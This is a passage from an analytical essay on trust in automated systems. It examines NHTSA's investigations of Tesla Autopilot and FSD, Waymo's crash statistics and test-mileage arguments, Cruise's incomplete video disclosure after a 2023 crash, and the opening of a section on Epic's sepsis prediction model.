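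Tesla changes these systems by sending new software to cars already on the road, and a new version can reach owners within days of release. This can be an advantage. While NHTSA was investigating a feature that lets owners move a parked car remotely, Tesla sent out six updates to it, according to the electric-car news site Electrek. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2026.

Updates can also make FSD drive worse. Reuters (2026) interviewed nine former Tesla workers who had labelled video from customers' cars to train FSD. Two of them said that each update improved some driving behaviour and worsened other behaviour. One said the number of miles between drivers' interventions went "up and down like the stock market". Boeing gave MCAS more power once, after the safety analysis, but Tesla revises its software routinely. An owner's good experience may therefore come from software that is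 no longer in the car.

### Why quiet trips make drivers less ready

Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake once in every 10,000 miles, and each mistake will cause a crash unless the driver steps in. Dana uses the system for three ten-mile trips a day. She can expect about 1,000 uneventful trips for each mistake, which is 11 months of driving. If mistakes occur at random, the chance that she sees none in *n* trips is

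(1 − 1/1,000)ⁿ

A driver like Dana has a 90 percent chance of seeing no dangerous mistakes in her first 100 trips and a 37 percent chance of seeing none in her first 1,000. If 100,000 people drive as she does, their cars will still make about 300 dangerous mistakes every day.

Suppose engineers cut the system's mistakes to a tenth. Dana can then expect to wait nine years for a mistake, and she may sell the car before she sees one. Whether she is safer depends on how the wait affects her attention. If she used to catch 99 out of 100 mistakes and now catches only 90, her expected crash rate is still one per million miles. These catch rates are invented, and a real driver's attention might fall by less. But they show why nobody can work out the safety of a supervised system from the software's error rate alone.

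Psychologists have studied this kind of watching since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours to spot occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour, even though the jumps came every few minutes, far more often than the event Dana is watching for, which comes about once a year.

The video labellers, by contrast, saw mistakes from the whole fleet, including near misses with pedestrians. Seven of them told Reuters they would not trust FSD to drive them. Reuters did not see the videos, and people whose job is to study a system's errors tend to think badly of it. Neither group saw a representative sample. Dana could see only her own car, but Tesla could see both the errors and the miles driven without them.

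### Evidence from crashes

NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot provides the best evidence that real drivers stop paying attention. The agency's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports an analysis of video and data logs from crashes in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit something ahead of it. For 109 of these crashes, investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver.

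| Time for which the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 |

In more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. In 82 percent of the 135 incidents where investigators could determine how the driver responded, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. One car hit a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina, although both the bus and the child would have been visible to an attentive driver.

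The sample includes only crashes, not cases where drivers looked up in time and braked. It therefore cannot show how often attention lapses, or how many of these drivers would have been distracted in an ordinary car. It does show that a driver watching the road could have avoided most of the crashes. NHTSA also found that the drivers had satisfied Autopilot's attention checks before they crashed, so the checks were evidently passing people who were not watching the road.

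By contrast, Tesla reports 67 percent less driver fatigue with FSD in its North American data for 2025. That may well be true, but a driver who isn't tired can still be distracted by a phone.

### The investigation and the recall

NHTSA opened the investigation in August 2021 because Teslas on Autopilot kept hitting stationary emergency vehicles. It eventually reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside 489 of them, for example because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. The other 467 fell into three groups:

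- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, and 14 people died.
- In 145, the car left a slippery road, often in conditions for which Tesla did not recommend Autopilot.
- In 111, the driver had switched off Autosteer by turning the wheel, apparently without realising it. The cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered.

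NHTSA compared Autopilot with similar systems from other carmakers and called Tesla "an industry outlier". Autopilot was easy to switch on and took a great deal of control, but it did little to keep the driver involved and even discouraged involvement. A driver who tried to adjust the steering met resistance, and then Autosteer switched off. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed automatically.

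On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars in the United States that had Autopilot. Tesla accepted in its filing that the controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update which, according to the Tesla news site Teslarati, made visual alerts more prominent, simplified switching Autosteer on and off, added checks on the driver, and suspended people who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

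NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and on the same day opened another into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives several reasons. Updated cars had been in another 20 crashes of the kinds that led to the recall. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Tesla had also released updates outside the recall that seemed to address the same problems.

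It is hard to conclude much from twenty crashes among two million cars without knowing how far those cars had driven on Autopilot. NHTSA's own test is better evidence. Investigators obscured the camera that watches the driver in cars with and without the update and found no difference in when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). The test covered only one situation, but in that situation a driver could be looking anywhere without the camera detecting it.

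By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or nearly 99 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure shows how many cars have the new software, but not whether their drivers pay more attention. NHTSA's inquiry into that question was still open in May 2026, more than two years after it began.

### What the names tell drivers

NHTSA objected to the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control, which may lead people to trust the system too much. Other carmakers mostly chose words such as "assist" or "team". "Full Self-Driving" suggests even more strongly that the car drives itself, though the word "Supervised" after it largely contradicts this.

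Tesla's executives have added to the confusion. In July 2025 its chief financial officer compared an FSD subscription to having a personal chauffeur. That November its chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders that Tesla was almost comfortable letting people text while FSD drove, and would allow it within a month or two. Six months later, Reuters noted, Tesla had not done so, and it still warned on its website that FSD needed active supervision and did not make the car autonomous.

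The name and a year of smooth trips both encourage Dana to trust the car, and only its repeated warnings to pay attention counter that trust. Those warnings could arguably keep owners from being misled by the name. The smooth trips probably influence Dana more than the name does, but no evidence here separates the effect of the name from that of the car's actual performance.

In December 2025 a California judge ruled that Tesla had used deceptive marketing for Autopilot. Two senators cited the ruling in a letter asking NHTSA to examine Tesla's safety claims (Senator Markey's office, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising nationally, had brought no enforcement action against Tesla by May 2026.

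European regulators have had more influence on the name because Tesla needs their approval first. Tesla now sells FSD in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving" because of regulators' concerns, according to *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026). The new name accurately describes a Level 2 system.

### Who is responsible when the driver looks away

Tesla says the driver is responsible. It warns owners that they must supervise the car, and has often cited those warnings when people sued it over serious crashes. This is a better defence than Boeing had, because Boeing kept MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

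A Miami jury considered the argument in 2025. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Florida when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The jury held Tesla 33 percent responsible and awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company.

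Tesla has appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or roughly $130 million. According to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese news report, the attorneys general argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation and that the trial court should have applied a limit in Florida law.

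The jury's division of responsibility is a reasonable answer to Tesla's argument. McGee knew he was supposed to watch the road and did not, and the verdict left most of the blame with him. But a company that relies on human attention as its main safeguard has to consider whether drivers will stay attentive. NHTSA called the misuse of Autopilot "foreseeable". If a manufacturer can foresee that some drivers will look away, warning them not to is a weak precaution when it could also build a car that detects their inattention sooner.

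The case also shows how slowly liability works. The verdict came six years after the crash, and by then Tesla had recalled two million cars for inadequate controls on drivers.

### The investigations of Full Self-Driving

In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating whether FSD could detect when visibility was too poor for its cameras to work properly. Tesla had started removing radar in 2021 to rely on cameras alone, so glare, fog or dust could blind the system. The company added software to detect these conditions and alert the driver.

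NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026, a step that often comes before a recall, and extended it to about 3.2 million cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until just before impact. It also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began developing an improvement in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash, and judged that it might have made a difference in three of the nine cases. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the improvement or which cars had it.

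These failures are harder for a driver to handle than those in the calculation about Dana, who knows that the system may make a mistake at any time. A driver facing low sun may assume that the car detects hazards better than she does, and a warning a moment before impact comes too late to correct that assumption. In July 2026 NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that they had to intervene. NHTSA also asked about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", but the request does not reveal what the document contains.

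A separate investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns traffic violations such as running red lights and turning into oncoming lanes. It began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, a car on FSD entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. Tesla updated the software the same week, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) by the Chinese news agency Xinhua (新华社).

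Fatal crashes continued to appear in federal records in late 2026. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) described one in which a Tesla crossed a highway median and killed a man. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three others. "Engaged" means only that a system was on, not that it caused the crash. Tesla withholds details that might settle the cause, claiming they are confidential business information. In their letter, the senators called Tesla the only company that regularly does this.

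Owners have kept using FSD despite a federal investigation. Tesla's public counter of miles driven on FSD rose from 6.4 billion in November 2025 to 8.2 billion about three months later. Mileage measures reliance but doesn't prove that owners' trust is blind. Most owners have probably never experienced a serious failure, and an investigation is easy to discount when their own cars drive well.

### Tesla's safety comparison

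Tesla's main argument for FSD is that people crash less often when they use it. In early 2026 it reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles in the United States and Canada, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. Tesla has claimed that this makes FSD about seven times safer than the average American driver, though its executives had said ten times in 2025.

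Reuters asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review the method and found a basic error. Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag or similar device went off, but compared them with all crashes in which a vehicle was towed, many of which are milder. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, repeated the calculation using only airbag crashes for both groups, Tesla's tenfold advantage fell to about threefold. If the error has a similar effect on the newer claim, the sevenfold advantage would fall to a little over twofold.

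Even that figure is not a fair comparison. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle 12.8, and newer cars of every make have features such as automatic emergency braking. Tesla also counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, while federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. Tesla's count therefore leaves out a crash that FSD set in motion if the driver took over six seconds before impact.

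In September 2026, to support its application for EU-wide approval, Tesla published a much better comparison, between FSD and Teslas driven manually with the usual safety features on. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard*, gives the European figures and says that Reuters verified the collision counts.

| Type of road | Collisions with FSD | Collisions with manual driving | How much lower the rate was with FSD |
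|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 3 in 65.5 million km | 137 in 578.1 million km | about 5 times |
| Other roads | 9 in 36.6 million km | 490 in 717.6 million km | just under 3 times |
| All roads | 12 in 102.1 million km | 627 in 1,295.7 million km | about 4 times |

Tesla's headline figure was the last one, 4.1 times. It somewhat overstates FSD's advantage, because FSD did 64 percent of its driving on highways, which have fewer collisions per kilometre, compared with 45 percent for manual driving. If FSD had kept the same collision rate on each type of road but driven the same mix of roads as the manual drivers, the advantage would have been about three times.

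Two-thirds fewer collisions would still be a large benefit, and chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. FSD had only nine collisions on ordinary roads, so the true average for that distance could plausibly be as high as 17, but even then its rate would be about a third lower than for manual driving. Both groups drove Teslas, which also largely removes the difference in vehicle age.

It does much less to account for the driver. Owners decide when to use FSD, and research shows that people often switch driver assistance off in complicated traffic. The hardest minutes of a journey may therefore count as manual driving, even on the same type of road. People who choose FSD may also differ from those who don't. The European data on FSD run from April to August, so they include no winter driving.

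If the advantage survives all these corrections, it would still come from the car and an attentive enough driver together. It could not justify letting that driver text, because the count leaves out the collisions that drivers prevented. It would also be consistent with everything NHTSA found, since a system can prevent many ordinary crashes and still cause others by making its driver less attentive.

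### Testing the driver and the car together

The Dutch vehicle authority approved FSD in April 2026 after an assessment that included more than 1,000 test runs. Nearly a dozen other countries have followed. *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reported that France rejected the system in July and Germany's transport minister backed it in October. EU countries may vote on it on 15 December 2026. Tesla argues that delay leads to more deaths, and 19,400 people died on EU roads in 2025. The argument deserves weight if the safety advantage in its data is real, which is a good reason to give independent researchers the data they need to check it.

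The most important question for a Level 2 system is whether ordinary owners will still respond to a failure in time after months of uneventful driving. Test runs by professionals cannot answer it, because professionals know they are looking for faults, so an assurance case for FSD would need evidence about ordinary owners. Researchers could record where owners look over months of driving, then bring them to a test track or simulator, stage a failure without warning and measure how quickly they respond. If many respond too late, the system needs earlier warnings, stricter attention checks or narrower limits on where it operates.

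Evidence about one software version may not apply to the next. But repeating a months-long study before every release would delay urgent repairs. A workable rule might allow narrow fixes quickly and require new evidence when an update changes how the car drives or monitors the driver. Regulators would at least need to know which version each car has.

They would also need to know how far the cars have driven. NHTSA requires carmakers to report certain crashes but not the mileage needed to calculate crash rates, so it cannot check Tesla's claims from the reports alone. The senators asked NHTSA to require mileage, road type and the method behind any safety claim made in public. With that information, an outsider could work out how much of Tesla's advantage in the United States remains when cars are compared on the same roads, as Tesla's European figures already allow.

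## Driverless taxis: how much driving shows that a car is safe

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to correct its mistakes, so its crash record reflects the machine's own driving far more directly than a supervised Tesla's does. Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, began as Google's self-driving project and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its cars do all the driving within areas the company has chosen, though they can request information from remote staff in unusual situations. Waymo's main rival was Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, until Cruise lost its California permits in October 2023.

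Passengers can do nothing useful about a software error, so they have to trust the company's testing and, in California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. At first, neither the company nor the DMV had much driving data to rely on. Between 2009 and 2015, Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, almost always with a trained operator ready to take over, and had 11 crashes. Researchers who compared this record with human driving could draw no conclusions about injuries or deaths. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how many miles would be enough to support such conclusions.

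### The test-mileage formula

Suppose a car has the same small chance *F* of a fatal failure in every mile it drives. Its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ, the same formula as for Dana's chance of seeing no dangerous mistakes. When *F* is tiny, this is almost exactly e^(−*Fn*).

A long run without a death is evidence that *F* is low, because a more dangerous car would probably have killed someone by then. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below *F*, testers need a run so long that a car with rate *F* would have had only a 5 percent chance of completing it:

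e^(−*Fn*) = 0.05, so *n* = −ln(0.05) / *F* ≈ 3 / *F*

In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

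They also warned that the human death rate would keep changing, and it has. The table applies the formula to their figures and to later ones from NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) and *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026).

| Period | US deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
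|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 1.73 | 173 million |
| 2013 | 1.09 | 275 million |
| 2021 | 1.38 | 217 million |
| 2025 (estimate) | 1.10 | 272 million |
| January to June 2026 (estimate) | 1.02 | 294 million |

The 2025 figure is the better current benchmark because the death rate is usually lower in the first half of the year.

By the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly the distance required at the 2025 rate. But that distance is enough only if nobody died along the way. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person. This death counts even though nobody would sensibly blame the Waymo, because the human death rate also includes deaths regardless of fault. With one death the required distance rises to about 431 million miles, and with two it rises to 572 million.

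Many safe cars would also fail the test. A car twice as safe as the average human driver would have only a 22 percent chance of covering 272 million miles without a death, so one death shows little about whether a car is safer than a human driver.

Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes much longer. If its true death rate were 20 percent lower, testers would need to drive it about 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing the difference with 95 percent confidence. Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week in early 2026, and at that pace 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years.

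Injuries are far more common than deaths, so it takes less driving to detect a change in their rate. Kalra and Paddock estimate that, at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, detecting a 20 percent improvement would take 161 million miles. Waymo passed that distance in 2025, and a larger improvement would take fewer miles to detect.

### New software and new roads

The formula assumes that every mile is equally risky, but Waymo, like Tesla, keeps updating its software, and each update can change the risk. A strict tester would therefore restart the count with each release. If a release lasted a month, Waymo's fleet would drive about 17 million miles on it, which is enough to detect a large change in injuries but far too little to detect a large change in deaths.

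Waymo pools miles from all its software releases and argues that recent ones dominate the total. This is largely true, since the fleet drove about 100 million of its 271 million miles in the first half of 2026. Waymo reported 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in its data through December 2025, and the same figure six months later, after the fleet had grown. Such a steady result would be unlikely if the newer software were much worse. But a single bad release that Waymo soon replaced might not show up in a pooled average.

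New driving conditions cause a similar problem. Quartz (2026) points out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The cities in its analysis also get little snow. Millions of safe miles in Phoenix are some reason to expect safe driving in Atlanta, but a weaker reason to expect it on icy roads or at freeway speeds, where the hazards are different.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

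Waymo's headline figure, 82 percent fewer injury crashes, comes from its own analysis. Waymo counts every crash it has to report to NHTSA in which anyone was allegedly injured, whoever was at fault. It compares that count with an estimate of how many such crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

The human benchmark comes from police records and mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates, and covers only passenger vehicles on surface streets. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because some neighbourhoods are more dangerous than others. It also corrects for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74 percent.

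Waymo also avoids a common mistake with units by counting crashed vehicles per mile for both its taxis and human drivers. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A taxi fleet counts every one of its cars that crashes, so comparing its rate with human drivers' crashes per mile would make it look twice as dangerous as equally careful drivers.

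| City | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All five | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's crash rate is similar across cities, but the benchmark rate for human drivers is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. San Francisco accounts for 30 percent of the miles but more than half of the crashes expected from human drivers, so the estimated overall reduction in crashes depends heavily on the San Francisco benchmark. If the true human rate there were half the benchmark, the overall reduction would still be about 76 percent.

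The improvement is largest at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes, compared with the 404 expected from the benchmark. It is much smaller for rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo's cars had 88 of these, compared with an expected 169.

A more serious question is whether the average human driver is the right comparison, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Someone choosing between a Waymo and a taxi with a sober professional driver would want to know how those two compare, but Waymo says there is no public data for that comparison across a wide range of crash types. The average driver is a more sensible benchmark for a city deciding whether to allow the service, if driverless trips replace a typical mix of human driving.

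### Checks by outsiders

Waymo has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and lets anyone download the data. This makes its record much easier to check than Tesla's. But Waymo's staff designed the comparison, so independent studies are valuable.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the institute found that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did across four cities, but a higher crash rate in Austin. Waymo opened to the public there only in 2025, so Austin probably contributed few of the study's miles, and the higher rate there may be due to chance.

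An earlier study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles also found a smaller reduction in crashes reported to the police (55 percent) than in injury crashes (80 percent), according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of driverless and human crashes. Waymo's cars seem to avoid serious collisions better than minor ones.

Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re checked safety another way, by studying insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that they found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than among drivers in general, and 90 percent fewer than among drivers of the latest cars. The newness of Waymo's cars therefore explains little of its advantage.

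### What the mileage can show about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough to detect a difference. At the national rate for human drivers, about three people would have died over 271 million miles. That rate is also a poor guide to city taxis because it includes motorcycles, rural roads and freeways.

The closest available measure combines serious injuries and deaths. Waymo's cars were in about three such crashes, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Allowing for chance, Waymo's true average for that distance could plausibly be as high as nine, still about 85 percent lower than for human drivers.

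This makes it likely that Waymo's cars also cause fewer deaths, because fatal crashes usually have the same causes as other serious ones. But this inference could fail if the software had a rare fault that was unusually deadly. Waymo has also used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But simulating past crashes can't reveal mistakes that only a machine would make.

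### School buses

A car can drive dangerously for months without adding to the injury count. In September 2025 a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing to let children off. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. By late November the school district in Austin had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymos, and said five of them happened after the company updated its software to prevent such passes.

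Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars over the fault in December 2025. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order changes, began its own inquiry.

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, by some estimates tens of millions of times a year in the United States. A fair comparison would need the number of passes per bus encountered, which has not been published for either human drivers or Waymo. Even if Waymo did better than people on that measure, its mistakes would be troubling because all its cars run much the same software, so a fault that one car shows at a bus stop is probably present in the whole fleet.

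### The freeway ban

Waymo had opened freeways to passengers in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). In May 2026, several of its cars drove into stretches of highway closed for construction. Waymo stopped using freeways and in June recalled nearly 4,000 cars to correct the fault. Its cars were returning to freeways by late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

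It happened again on 5 November, when three Waymos entered a construction closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). At about the same time, another Waymo appeared to be trying to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic.

The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, effective 11 November. It found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt on Route 101 and no collision had occurred (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). It also suspended freeway rides in other states, its second halt of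 the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). *Carscoops* reported that by the end of November Waymo had issued two safety recalls on the same day, one of which still had no fix.

Waymo's excellent injury record could not have resolved the DMV's concern. Its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too few miles, and its injury count doesn't include cars that enter a work zone without hitting anyone. The failures also recurred after a recall meant to prevent them, as Autopilot's failures had after Tesla's recall.

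The DMV also acted before anyone was hurt, whereas the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash. The DMV withdrew permission only for freeways. Waymo's cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets, *Fortune* reported in November 2026. Such a limited restriction is roughly what calibrated trust requires of a regulator, since the evidence against Waymo concerned freeways and the evidence in its favour came from city streets.

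### Cruise and the missing part of the video

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then misclassified the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise staff met officials the next day. According to the DMV, the staff showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and the DMV learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise soon stopped driverless service across the country and recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision.

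Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm reported in January 2024 that staff had meant the video to show what had happened, but played it over poor internet connections and did not mention the dragging. It criticised the company's leaders and their hostility to regulators but did not conclude that they had set out to deceive anyone. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

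The crash alone might have been enough for a suspension, since dragging an injured person is a terrible failure. But officials already had doubts about Cruise. In August 2023, the company had halved its San Francisco fleet at the DMV's request after one of its taxis collided with a fire engine. In a 2024 comparison of crash rates in the city, Chen and Shladover found a higher rate for Cruise's driverless cars than for Uber drivers and a lower one for Waymo's, though they considered the samples too small for firm conclusions.

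The concealment probably did more to make the loss of trust permanent. Cruise had changed the faulty software within weeks, but regulators depended on the company for nearly all the evidence that the change worked, including video, computer logs and test results. Once Cruise had left out the most important fact about a crash, regulators had reason to doubt everything else it sent them. Their distrust was reasonable, because withholding that fact was evidence of how the company would handle the next failure.

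Cruise never carried passengers without a driver again. It resumed some supervised testing in 2024, but General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis that December, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. General Motors cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, but losing more than a year of service had also made the commercial case much worse.

### The argument that delay costs lives

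If nobody can prove that driverless cars prevent deaths until people use them, requiring proof first would keep them off the road indefinitely. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model of how short-term risks might lead to larger long-term gains. A companion report, *The Enemy of Good*, uses the model to compare two policies. One allowed driverless cars on sale once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver, and the other waited until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Over the long run, the early policy saved more lives in nearly all of the 500 scenarios, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands.

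If driverless cars did a tenth of American driving and were 10 percent safer, they would save about 370 lives a year, based on the 36,640 road deaths in 2025. Waiting for the next improvement would lose those lives, and it might also delay that improvement, since engineers discover many faults only in real traffic. Waymo cites RAND's finding to defend its expansion.

By Kalra and Paddock's method, it would take about 51 billion miles of driving to show that the cars really do reduce deaths by 10 percent. If the cars did a tenth of American driving, they would cover that distance in about eight weeks, and roughly 500 people would die in crashes involving them. If the cars were 10 percent safer, as their makers had promised, about 56 more people would have died over the same distance with human drivers. If they were 10 percent worse, the public would have been test subjects for a product that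 killed more people than the drivers it replaced.

The case for early use therefore depends on other good evidence that the cars are at least somewhat safer. It also requires that the cars keep improving, that their owners withdraw them quickly if they turn out to be dangerous, and that public trust survives the early failures. A company that launches too soon and hides a crash can delay the whole technology, and if the case for early use is right, that delay would lead to more deaths.

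An average can also hide who bears the risk. A fleet might save many passengers and still endanger road workers, who never chose to ride in it. That makes the DMV's freeway ban easy to defend, even if Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers overall.

The argument is strong for Waymo's service on the city streets where it already operates. An 82 percent reduction in injury crashes leaves a wide margin for error, and stopping the service until Waymo could prove a reduction in deaths would probably hurt many people. The argument is much weaker for returning the cars to freeways before Waymo has shown that they recognise a closed lane.

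### Testing the situations that miles rarely supply

Kalra and Paddock recommended combining road mileage with simulation, tests of particular scenarios and small pilot programmes, under rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives. Waymo already does much of this, and before each release it checks the software against the limits in its safety case. The problems with school buses and construction zones show that those checks need more realistic versions of situations that are rare on the road but predictable.

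The formula for test mileage also works for such situations. To be 95 percent confident that a car fails to stop for a school bus less than once in 100 encounters, testers need about 300 encounters in a row without a failure. They could stage these on a closed course in a few weeks. Repeating the same scene 300 times would prove little, so the tests should vary the light, the traffic, the position of the bus and whether a child is visible. Construction zones vary even more, and an outside body should choose some of the layouts so that engineers cannot prepare for them.

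A company that moves onto a new type of road should start with a small fleet there and report the results separately from its earlier driving. The reports should include dangerous acts that cause no crash, such as passing a school bus or entering a work zone, and how many times the cars met each situation. After a serious crash, regulators should receive the complete video and computer logs directly, so that they don't depend on the company to disclose the most serious details.

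## The Epic sepsis model: hospital software used before outside testing

Unlike a Waymo passenger, who knows that software is driving, a patient in an American hospital may not know that software is estimating her risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Her doctors and nurses see the result and decide whether to act on it.

Sepsis is a severe response to infection in which the patient's organs start to fail. One in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Treatment has to start early because mortality rises 4 percent with each hour's delay, according to Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. But early sepsis is hard to tell from other illnesses, and doctors can often be certain only afterwards. A warning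 a few hours ahead could save lives if it were accurate enough.

### A model inside the medical record

Epic Systems sells electronic records software, which 56 percent of American hospitals and health systems used in 2021. The company built a sepsis model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and released it in 2018. The model combined items in a patient's record, each with a fixed weight, into a score from 0 to 100. The software could alert staff when the score passed a threshold the hospital had chosen.

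University researchers had developed many sepsis models, but few hospitals adopted them. Epic's model had an advantage because it came with the records system that staff already used to write notes and order drugs. By 2021 the model had 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals.

Epic told these hospitals that its sepsis model was highly accurate, but nobody independent had checked, so they had little to go on except Epic's own figures. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* describes how Karandeep Singh, who chaired a committee on machine learning at the University of Michigan's health system, became curious about such products. Hospitals also had a reason to want the model to work, since federal agencies judge them on sepsis. They already depended on Epic's records system, which made the model easy to switch on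 but didn't show that it could detect sepsis.

### The test at Michigan

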